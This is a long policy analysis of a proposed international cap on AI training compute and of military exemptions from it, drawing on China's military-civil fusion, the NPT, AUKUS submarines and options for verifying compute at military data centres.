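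Some Chinese scholars also doubt the nuclear analogy that many cap proposals rest on. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the nuclear analogy trap"), argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its technical nature and its effects on security. They add that treating the United States and China like the Cold War superpowers leaves out other countries. A cap with matching exemptions for Washington and Beijing would fit the pattern they criticise.

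### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of using civilian research and industry to serve the armed forces, and military technology for civilian purposes. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new commission to run it in 2017. That year the government's AI development plan called for regular cooperation between the armed forces, universities and companies. Chinese officials have used the phrase much less since American officials began citing it as a reason for sanctions, and it doesn't appear in the 2025 white paper, but the aim seems to have survived. In March 2024 Xi told military delegates to the National People's Congress to raise "strategic capabilities in emerging fields", and even the Party committee at a provincial medicines regulator circulated the instruction to its members (Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2024)).

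Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups won many of the contracts, but so did universities and private firms with no obvious military ties. In 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a private AI company, was helping China's military and intelligence services. This accusation comes from a rival government. The armed forces could also use DeepSeek's models without the company's help, because the models are free to download.

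A treaty would have difficulty separating military from civilian computing at China's supercomputing centres. The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology designed Tianhe-2, which serves universities and companies from the national centre in Guangzhou. The United States restricted chip sales to the centre in 2015 because it believed that Tianhe machines were supporting nuclear weapons work. If a training cap exempted a list of military sites, Beijing would have to decide whether the Guangzhou centre belonged on it, and could call the centre either military or civilian with some truth. Calling it military would let its users train above the cap but make it harder for the centre to buy foreign chips.

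Chinese spokespeople have replied to criticism of military-civil fusion by saying that other countries, including the United States, do the same. American laboratories and contractors do mix civilian and military work, but outsiders can check more of it than they can in China. American agencies publish many of their contracts, companies can take the government to court, and Anthropic openly refused terms the Pentagon wanted. China's intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese firm's promise to stay out of a military programme would carry little weight abroad.

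Foreign governments may exaggerate how well military-civil fusion works. Private firms have complained for years about secrecy rules and about state-owned rivals that get the best contracts, and a company with customers abroad risks American sanctions if it sells to the Chinese armed forces. For a treaty, though, the main problem is uncertainty about who uses civilian computers. American inspectors who found a large civilian cluster in Hangzhou couldn't be sure that the armed forces weren't using it, and if military training were exempt, the inspectors would have no clear rule for objecting to a training run there.

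### What an exemption would be worth to China

China's shortage of advanced chips makes a strict cap more attractive to it. In the 2025 survey by Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about five times as much AI supercomputing power as China. That advantage would matter much less under a cap with no exemptions than when both sides train the largest models they can, because each side's largest training run would be the same size. The United States could still run more copies of its models.

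An exemption could restore the American advantage. Suppose each country exempted the same small share of its chips, amounting to 100,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 20,000 in China. At 40% utilization, the American laboratories could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months, while the Chinese ones would need four years. If each country instead exempted the same number of chips, their exempt capacity would be equal, but China would have to exempt five times as large a share of its total.

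| Terms of the exemption | US time to 10^27 FLOP | Chinese time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: 100,000 US chips, 20,000 Chinese | 10 months | 4 years |
| Equal numbers: 100,000 chips each | 10 months | 10 months |

On these figures, Beijing should prefer no exemption, or one with equal numbers. The calculation changes if China's chip shortage eases. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), reports a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on AI growth worldwide. China can build power plants quickly, so if electricity became its main limit too, exempt computing would be worth more to it each year. American export controls still restrict China's access to the best chips.

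Chinese developers have also done well with the resources they have. Zhou notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, came fourth among 189 models in an independent ranking in July 2026. Moonshot published the model's parameters, so the Chinese armed forces can run it on their own servers. If a cap took effect, they could keep using a fairly capable model without training anything, as could anyone else who had downloaded it. Leaders who think China is about to catch up may not want to accept a cap now, with or without an exemption.

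For China, the biggest drawback of an exemption might be restricted access to chips. The United States justifies its export controls mainly by the risk that Chinese armed forces will use American technology. A treaty that let those forces train above the cap would confirm the risk, and the states that control the supply would have good reason to keep the controls. If China accepted inspections at its military sites, it would have a much better case for lifting the controls. Beijing could run its exempt programme on chips made in China, but foreigners know less about how many of those exist, so they would find any limit on the programme harder to believe.

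Beijing may care more about keeping inspectors away than about being free to train above the cap. Foreign inspectors at a military data centre could learn how well Chinese chips perform and how few there are, which China might want to hide even if it never intended to break the cap. China might therefore accept the same training limit as everyone else but fight hard over inspectors' access.

### If Washington asked first

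An American request for an exemption would be awkward for Beijing, because China has often condemned special treatment of this kind. The white paper opposes "exceptionalism, and double standards", and Qing rejects placing one country's security above that of others. China has also opposed a specific military exemption, for the fuel in Australia's planned nuclear submarines, which would be outside normal IAEA inspection. The white paper insists that the agency's members decide on the arrangements by consensus, which would give China a veto. If China later wanted to exempt its own military chips from inspection, other governments could cite these positions against it.

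China probably wouldn't let principle stop it from seeking the same exemption as the United States. It holds the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, like the United States, has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Chinese negotiators would most likely denounce an American exemption and ask for an equal one. They could then present their own programme as a response to Washington's, which would damage China's standing with other countries less than asking first.

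The timing of the American demand would also matter. If it came during the talks, the State Council could approve a revised Chinese draft, and the two exemptions would enter the text together. If it came from the Senate as a reservation after signature, China would be asked to accept new terms for a treaty its leaders had already settled. It could demand a matching change or leave the treaty unratified in the Standing Committee. Beijing might expect a reservation and wait for the Senate to vote before ratifying.

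An American offer to do without an exemption would test China's position better. If the United States agreed to cap AI training by its own armed forces and open its laboratories under managed access, Beijing could no longer blame its refusal on double standards. Nobody knows how Beijing would answer, and the question may not arise soon. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, the economist García Herrero (2026) concluded from the September summit that neither government intends to slow down, though this is an interpretation of their behaviour. Neither Beijing's white paper nor the *Qiushi* essay takes a position on a training cap, so China has neither requested nor ruled out an exemption in those texts.

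## How an exemption looks to other states

If the United States and China agreed on a training cap, they would need most other governments to help enforce it. Those governments would have to register their chips, stop smugglers from using their ports and give up the chance to train the largest models themselves. They might be less willing to do this if the American and Chinese armed forces could lawfully train above the limit. Nobody has negotiated such a deal, so the best evidence of how other states would react comes from nuclear weapons, where governments have argued over a similar inequality since the 1960s.

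### What counts as equal

Governments that demand equal obligations may mean different things by "equal." A treaty can apply the same rules to every state, or it can ask each state to give up about as much as the others in practice. It can also put heavier duties on the states that have the most power or did the most to cause the problem. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals took this last approach. It gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them.

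| Arrangement | Same words for all | Similar burden for all | Heavier duties for the powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap with no exemption | Yes | No, the leading AI states give up most | Yes, in effect |
| Exemption open to every party | Yes | No, states with large military computing give up least | No |
| Exemption for the United States and China only | No | No | No |

The United States and China would lose the most at first under a uniform cap, because their companies train most of the models it would forbid. Poorer countries would lose less now but might never get the chance to catch up.

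An exemption open to every party on the same terms would most benefit the countries with the most chips. If each party could exempt 0.5% of the AI chips on its territory, and the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data follow the national shares that Pilz and colleagues found in 2025, the United States could exempt about 76,000 chips and China about 15,000. All other countries together could exempt about 10,000, and a country with 1% of the world's chips could exempt about 1,000. At 40% utilization, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 13 months on the American exempt chips and 80 years on the 1,000 chips of the smaller country.

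Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the exemption would benefit states much more equally. The same 1,000 chips could exceed that cap in a month, and at 2025 prices they would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. But dozens of armies could then lawfully exceed the cap, so the cap would restrain very few of the states it was meant for.

### The discrimination objection

States without large military computing could object to the exemption as follows:

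1. Supplier states refuse to sell AI chips to some countries on the ground that training above the cap endangers everyone.
2. They accept the cap themselves, which shows that they believe in the danger and aren't simply protecting their lead.
3. An exemption lets their own armed forces continue the training that they call dangerous.
4. They can therefore no longer use the danger to justify refusing chips to others.

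The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies openly on the first premise when it denies non-members access to AI chips "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". The objection also assumes that the danger doesn't depend on who owns the computer. A government that trusted both the Pentagon and the Chinese military to train safely could reject that assumption, but there are probably few such governments.

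The danger from large training programmes could be real even if the supplier states are hypocritical about it. If each programme adds some risk, two exempt programmes are safer than twenty, and Norway or Kenya could sensibly prefer two. But the supplier states could no longer say that everyone was making the same sacrifice. They would have to argue that other countries gain from an unequal rule, and those countries could ask for something in return.

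How much other states would gain from limits with exemptions depends on the danger. If the main worry is that criminals will steal a powerful model, having fewer programmes helps a good deal. If a single training run could produce a system nobody can control, two large, competing exempt programmes might account for most of the risk, and other states would have given up their own training for a small improvement in safety.

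### What the exempt states could offer

Although the wording of an exemption lets any party use it, a right to train on 100,000 chips is worthless to a state that can't buy them, and the supplier states decide which states can.

A better reply is that other countries would gain safety or access to technology. Many states renounced nuclear weapons partly because their neighbours did the same, and that benefit didn't depend on what the five nuclear powers did. The NPT also promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under a training cap, a state might value knowing that its neighbours were staying below the limit, and it might get a reliable supply of chips for running existing models. The state would gain less if another country's exempt military could use more capable models to spy on it or break into its networks.

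The exempt states could also promise to reduce the exemption over time, but the promise would need terms that outsiders can check. On the related question of when governments should relax limits on AI, Finke proposes that any condition should track the real risk and leave no doubt about when it has been met. Finke found that none of the treaties surveyed, including the NPT, set criteria for ending the treaty altogether. The NPT's promise of disarmament is similarly vague and remains unfulfilled after more than fifty years.

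### The nuclear bargain

India took part in the NPT negotiations but never signed the treaty. In 1965 the UN General Assembly had called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Indian diplomats objected that the final text let five countries go on building nuclear weapons while everyone else gave them up. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, then defended the 1998 tests in an essay called "Against Nuclear Apartheid".

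Resentment of the treaty may not have been India's main motive. When Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee explained the 1998 nuclear tests in a letter to President Bill Clinton, he wrote mostly about China and Pakistan. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China had tested its first bomb two years later, so India might well have built weapons even under a fairer treaty.

India later accepted a military exemption of its own. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters lifted their ban on sales to India, which had agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors while keeping its military ones closed. The Indian government decided which reactors counted as civilian. Indian analysts have continued to criticise the NPT from outside the treaty, and *NPT Review Conference 2026*, published by the New Delhi defence institute IDSA, describes the treaty's authority and its ability to bring about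 disarmament as increasingly in question.

The states that did join obtained Article VI, in which every party promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline and no limit on the number of weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude such negotiations. But when the Marshall Islands sued several nuclear powers for failing to do so, the court dismissed the cases in 2016 because it found no legal dispute to decide.

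The world's stock of nuclear warheads has nevertheless fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Most of the fall followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, so Article VI probably accounts for little of it. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026, and China is enlarging its arsenal.

The NPT's other members once had leverage over the nuclear powers because the treaty required its members to decide, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Indonesia and several other countries wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time. In May 1995 the members instead extended it indefinitely, without a vote, along with a set of commitments that included a complete test ban by 1996 and talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. The test ban is still not in force, and the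 talks have produced no treaty. Because the extension was indefinite, members can no longer respond by letting the NPT lapse.

Many states without nuclear weapons pursued a separate treaty to ban them. By the end of the failed 2015 review conference, 107 states had endorsed a pledge to work towards a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Failure of Review Conference Brings World Close to Nuclear Cataclysm, Warn Activists* (2015). In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

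### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's latest review conference, held in New York, ended on May 22, 2026, the third in a row to finish without an agreed final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a passage stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the passage and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

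A single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, as Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, so the inequality between members does not explain all of this. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.

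Inequality seems to have made matters worse without being the immediate cause. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war with Iran and the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. Hanson's *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) treats structural inequality and unmet disarmament duties as long-standing strains that recent events have worsened.

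The lost document would have changed little. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) calls it very modest because it would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and decisions from 1995, 2000 and 2010. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

### Australia's submarines

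Australia's plan to buy nuclear-powered submarines tests the exemption in paragraph 14, the procedure for taking submarine fuel out of normal inspection. Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, the United States and Britain would help Australia acquire eight of the submarines in the 2030s and 2040s. Any other non-nuclear member of the NPT could use the same procedure, but few can build a reactor that fits inside a submarine or have an ally willing to supply one.

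China has led the opposition. It argues that nuclear-weapon states have never before transferred weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear state in this way, that doing so defeats the purpose of the NPT, and that inspectors couldn't be sure Australia hadn't diverted any. It disputes that paragraph 14 covers the case and wants a special committee, open to all IAEA members, to discuss it. At the agency's annual conference in 2022, China proposed a resolution against the plan but withdrew it for lack of support.

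Australia replies that it will receive the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, and promises not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the programme. On September 10, 2026, the British diplomat Sonia Farrey spoke for the three partners at the IAEA's board of governors. She argued that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors, and that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment as long as the transfers are not for weapons and follow the safeguards rules.

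In the speech, which the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office published, Farrey also called China's agenda item "politically motivated" and defended Australia's right to negotiate with the agency in confidence. Australia and the agency had not yet agreed on terms. She said the arrangement would come to the board for "appropriate action" once they did, which leaves open whether the board could reject it.

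The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has treated the matter mainly as a technical one. He has said the agency must make sure the project creates no proliferation risk, and he has reported favourably on the partners' cooperation. He has continued the talks with Australia without waiting for member states to settle China's objections.

Indonesia's response may be a better guide to how excluded states would behave, because Indonesia is neither an AUKUS partner nor a nuclear power. In 2022 it warned the NPT's members that submarine fuel posed a proliferation risk and urged them to fill the gap in the rules. In July 2024 it held a meeting in Geneva and invited the IAEA and the countries that had submitted papers on the subject, including those developing the technology (Delaflora Cassol and Revill, 2025, *Strengthening NPT Safeguards Regime Naval Nuclear Propulsion Development*).

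Elbahtimy, in *10 Issues to Watch in the 2026 Review Conference*, thinks Indonesia and Malaysia raised their concerns only timidly in 2022. A month after the Geneva meeting, Indonesia signed a defence cooperation agreement with Australia. Indonesia evidently disliked the precedent, but not enough to damage relations with a neighbour over it.

Some of the strongest criticism has come from inside Australia. In November 2026 an independent inquiry, whose members included a former head of the armed forces, called AUKUS the country's worst defence decision and recommended ending the submarine purchase, according to Xinhua's *Inquiry urges Australian gov't to terminate AUKUS pact* (2026). Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, had reason to publicise the inquiry. The findings it quotes concern cost, delays and dependence on the United States, not fairness to other NPT members.

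### Speeches and behaviour

The nuclear record suggests that states that resent unequal rules complain much more often than they change policy. Hanson counts 191 parties to the NPT, with Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea outside it. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and none has left in protest at the inequality itself. The countries that joined the 2017 ban treaty stayed in the NPT and continue to accept inspections under it.

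The clearest effect on policy is that some states refuse additional duties. About 140 countries have accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, but Brazil and Egypt have refused. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Egypt objects partly because Israel remains outside the NPT. Both governments have other motives, such as Brazil's interest in protecting its enrichment technology and submarine programme, but the treaty's inequality gives them a respectable reason for refusing.

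States may also respond to an exemption by asking to use it. Brazil submitted a paper on its naval reactor programme and safeguards to the 2026 conference, according to a list published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* highlights an article on how South Korea and Japan, as well as Australia, are pursuing nuclear-powered submarines. These countries are worried about their neighbours' navies and would probably want the submarines anyway, but the Australian case makes it harder to refuse them.

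A training cap would probably suffer more than the NPT from grudging cooperation. If customs officers in a trading hub search less carefully for smuggled chips, they could miss a few thousand, which may be enough to exceed a low limit. Some governments without large military computing programs would have considerable leverage, notably those of the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply essential chip-making machines and memory. If these states thought the rules unfair and withheld their help, the United States and China would find it hard to control the chip supply.

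### A council of two

An exemption might add to other inequalities. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China. It would appoint the head of the technical body, set policy and adopt a budget that its members would pay for. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could admit other members, and Scher and colleagues expect that states with specific leverage over AI might get seats.

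The remaining parties could suggest amendments, which the council would have to consider but could reject, and could attend a review conference every three years. An amendment would take effect once the council's members agreed on it, and nobody else would have to ratify it.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement, although those countries could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could usually buy chips from one another, but each transfer of chip-making equipment would need the council's consent. A country that joined without a chip industry could therefore import the equipment to build one only if both the United States and China approved.

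The draft would let members, as a last resort, sabotage or attack data centres in any country working towards superintelligence in breach of its rules. The other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. At the 2026 NPT conference, Iran complained about attacks of this kind, so the precedent may make some governments more suspicious of the agreement.

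An earlier version of the draft gave other countries much more influence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a conference in which every party has one vote, and a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Exceptions for training above the cap would need a two-thirds council vote, so the five permanent members would need the support of at least five elected members to grant themselves one. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it can change the rules quickly and reflects which countries lead in AI.

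As written, the draft at least holds the United States and China to the same training limits as everyone else. A military exemption would add extra freedom to the extra power they already have. A Brazilian laboratory would need written approval for a training run of 10^23 FLOP from both American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could refuse or demand changes, while an exempt American weapons laboratory could do a run ten thousand times as large without Brazil's approval.

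Other governments would have to consider this possibility even if the original text contained no exemption, because the council could add one by amendment after they joined. A member that objected could withdraw only by giving up its larger clusters. Governments that noticed this might demand a say over amendments before signing.

### What other governments have said about AI limits

Few governments other than those of the United States and China have taken a public position on a training cap. In 2025 and 2026, developing countries mostly asked for more access to AI and a larger role for the UN. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries endorsed a statement that made narrowing digital divides a priority. That July, the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, called for the UN to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to share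 in the technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that also emphasised wider access and set no limit on training.

The General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, both limited to non-military uses. When it approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. This suggests broad support for an international process, but accepting a panel that writes reports commits governments to much less than accepting a cap would.

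Many of the same countries want limits on military AI. In December 2025, more than 100 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, while the United States and Russia voted against it. A cap that exempted armed forces would therefore restrict the civilian AI these countries want without limiting the military uses that worry them.

Wealthier middle powers are more concerned about depending on the two leaders. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the great powers and the largest computing companies. A Canadian government with that aim would probably object to an agreement in which two powers set the limits and exempted themselves, though Carney wasn't discussing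 a training cap.

A US plan to ration chip exports provides more direct evidence. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed to let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips freely and to limit most other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, to roughly 50,000 each through 2027 unless they met further conditions. Poland and the European Commission objected. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, partly because it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule, so it is unclear how much the foreign objections mattered. Under a training cap with a military exemption, the same countries could face limits on training as well as purchases, and the governments that set those limits could lawfully exceed them.

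## Arrangements between a full exemption and none

If the United States and China rejected both a full exemption for their armed forces and the inspections everyone else faces, they could settle on something in between. They might keep the cap on military computers but limit what inspectors see, exempt a small number of chips from it, or allow particular training runs under conditions. A rival will trust any of these arrangements only if inspectors can detect violations. At a military data centre, they would have to do this without learning what the computers are for.

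### What inspectors would need to see

The simplest check is to count the chips. The host lists every chip by serial number, and inspectors compare a random sample of racks with the list. Between visits, cameras pointed only at the racks can show whether anyone adds or removes hardware. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction, which would stop a host from reporting working chips as broken and installing them elsewhere.

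Inspectors would also have to monitor the site's gates. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stayed outside former missile plants but could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so a data centre would need much closer searches. A rival would learn from a count how many chips the site has and of what type, which China might prefer to hide, but would learn nothing about what the chips are used for.

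Separating AI data centres from other military facilities would make these arrangements easier to carry out. If the AI chips have their own building, fence, gate and power supply, inspectors can reach them without passing a warhead workshop. START similarly required intercontinental missiles to be kept away from space-launch sites. Scher and colleagues ask parties only to aim for such separation, but military sites would probably need a stricter requirement. Separation would be expensive at Lawrence Livermore because El Capitan's chips can do both weapons and AI work, so the Energy Department might have to buy a second machine.

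Inspectors can get some idea of what chips are doing from their power use. In a training run, the chips calculate, exchange results and update the model in step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a whole facility and finds that this cycle is visible at the power meter during training and fine-tuning but not during inference.

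In April 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, knew of no published study that measured how often such monitoring raises false alarms. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, supplied some figures from 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

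At an error rate of 3%, the classifier would mislabel about 190,000 of the 6.3 million five-second intervals in a year for each chip. If the errors were random, an hour of readings would be enough to tell whether a chip was training. But a host that had found a form of training the classifier always misclassified could use it all year. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20% slower, and a government could easily afford the extra computing time.

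Researchers have begun to study these tricks. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether operators can deceive a classifier that uses the chip's performance data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks the owner's declared workload against the current the chip draws.

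Sensors could also be used for spying, because attackers can extract secrets from a chip using detailed measurements of its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but most of the signal from AI work lay below 20 kilohertz, so a treaty sensor could probably take readings a few hundred times less often and still work.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make power readings harder to fake. The host runs its usual permitted work while an inspector, with temporary access to the code, records the power pattern. After that, the inspector no longer examines the code and checks only that the pattern stays the same. The inspector could live at the site and have little contact with home, which might reassure a weapons laboratory slightly.

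Inspectors could also check speed limits on the network links between groups of chips without seeing any data. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such limits could be ready within a year, but the method is becoming less effective. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and that nobody has worked out which speed limit would stop frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

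*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that records fingerprints of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre without showing the verifier its contents. The fingerprints could help the verifier determine whether several small military sites were training one model together, but they would provide little information about a training run that stayed inside one building.

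Records of total computation are the hardest to obtain. Inspectors could rerun parts of the host's log on a separate computer that both sides trust, but the log may not match the measurements even if the host is honest, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10^25 FLOP that takes 1.5 × 10^25. A state could hide a lot of extra training in a gap that size.

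H100 chips already count their operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the chip's built-in software, so a trustworthy meter needs new hardware. Ansari argues that the meter need only meet the standard that nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering must leave evidence but needn't be impossible.

### How soon the checks could be ready

The table sets Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 beside assessments from 2026, which are Ansari's except for the power readings.

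| Check | What it can establish | 2024 estimate | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and count | How much the site could compute | Under 1 year | Physical inspection is ready now |
| Monitoring of gates and fences | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | No separate rating |
| Limits on network links | Whether groups of chips can train together | Under 1 year | Near-term for external limits, but less useful as training methods change |
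| Power patterns | Whether chips are training | Under 2 years, with temporary access to code | 97% accuracy on one chip |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the log is true | 1 to 5 years | Still needs research |
| Secure monitoring hardware | Total computation | 2 to 5 years | 18 months to 4 years for meters on the chip, then about 4 years to spread widely |

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that secure hardware was still two to five years away, because they knew of no significant progress since a 2024 forecast gave that range. Less secure versions might take only months. The researchers think existing chips could be fitted with new monitoring equipment within one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

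*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly expects states to be able to get round both built-in features and attached sensors until engineers have done much more work. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies are available sooner, but nobody knows how effective they would be. The study concerns activities that use thousands of chips for months, and a smaller military project could fall within the sensors' margin of error and go undetected.

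Negotiators could therefore enforce a limit on the number of chips at a military site fairly soon, but a limit on how the military uses those chips would have to come later or would need much more intrusive inspection.

### The cap with managed access

The arrangement closest to no exemption keeps every military chip under the cap and restricts only inspection. Drafters would list the sensitive sites and specify what the host could withhold there. The host could withhold code, data, screens and the names of staff, and cover any equipment unrelated to AI, but it would have to let inspectors count the chips, look at the network cables and put a sensor on the power supply. If these checks left a reasonable doubt about compliance, the host would have to offer other proof or switch the chips off.

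Drafters couldn't copy managed access from the Chemical Weapons Convention unchanged, because it lets a host log off its computers. A managed-access clause would also have to specify how much evidence is enough. At a site with fewer than 80 H100-equivalents, counting the chips would show that nobody could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. A larger site might have to divide its chips into groups connected by slow links, or accept a resident inspector who knew its normal power pattern. Neither method is good enough today for a machine like El Capitan.

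Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one place. At a laboratory that maintains nuclear warheads, that option would exist only in theory. Negotiators might do better to guarantee that weapons simulation could continue on separate computers while the AI chips were off.

### A rival's approval for each run

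Military training above the cap could depend on the other government's consent. The carve-out paragraph in the draft by Scher and colleagues already allows exceptions that either the United States or China can veto. A military version would also require the requesting state to name the site, the number of chips, the dates, the maximum FLOP and the general purpose, but let it keep the training data secret. The other government would have perhaps 60 days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The clause should also limit each side to a fixed number of approved runs, since otherwise the two might trade approvals. If relations were bad, each would refuse the other's requests, and neither would have an exemption in practice.

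Approval before training is also a poor test of safety, because nobody can predict what the finished model will be able to do. The draft therefore lets its technical body pause a monitored run if the model shows worrying abilities. Inspectors would have to test the unfinished model to find them, and an army would probably object to that more than to requesting approval.

Chips could in principle enforce the agreement by blocking a large run until both governments had approved it with electronic signatures. Ansari rates this as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers haven't settled what should happen when one signatory doesn't respond. Written approval from inspectors at the site would serve much the same purpose.

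### A quota of exempt chips

A quota lets each state keep a fixed number of chips that inspectors may count but not otherwise monitor. Negotiators can choose the number so that the exempt chips are too slow to break the cap. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and an exempt site must not be able to reach it within a year. At 40% use, each H100-equivalent contributes:

989 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP per year

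10^25 ÷ (1.25 × 10^22) ≈ 800 chips

Those 800 chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices. Since they couldn't exceed the cap within the year, the quota would give the armed forces privacy rather than larger models. An army could fine-tune a model on secret reports, or run one for its intelligence staff, without a foreign inspector in the building. The quota couldn't serve the half a million people who use GenAI.mil almost every day, so most of the Pentagon's AI computing would stay outside it.

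The right number of exempt chips depends on the cap. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow only 80, while a cap of 10^27 would allow 80,000, enough to cover El Capitan's 44,500 but not the planned Solstice system.

Drafters would have to close several gaps:

- The quota should count H100-equivalents, because about 400 Blackwell chips could do the work of 800 H100s.
- If the site used 8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed, 320 chips would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year.
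- A patient laboratory could let a run continue into a second year, so the cap itself should still bind the site.
- The quota should cover all of a state's exempt sites together, and allies shouldn't be able to pool theirs. Thirty allies with 800 chips each could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days.

Counting the declared chips doesn't show that a state has no others. A site with 800 H100-equivalents draws roughly 0.8 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The program would probably miss a second, undeclared site of 800 chips, so the quota would depend on tracking chips from the factory.

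States could negotiate different quotas or give every party the same one. Different quotas would let the United States and China protect more of the computing they already have, but other governments would see this as another privilege for powerful states. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent for equal quotas. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. An equal quota of 800 chips would also be unusually fair in practice, because most governments could afford to fill it.

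### How better methods erode the quota

At the low estimate, training methods improve threefold each year. The table shows how that would change what 800 chips can do, and how far negotiators would have to cut the quota to keep its original effect.

| Years after signing | A year's work on 800 chips, in terms of today's methods | Time to match a 10^25 FLOP run of today | Quota with the original effect |
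|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 12 months | 800 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 | 4 months | 267 |
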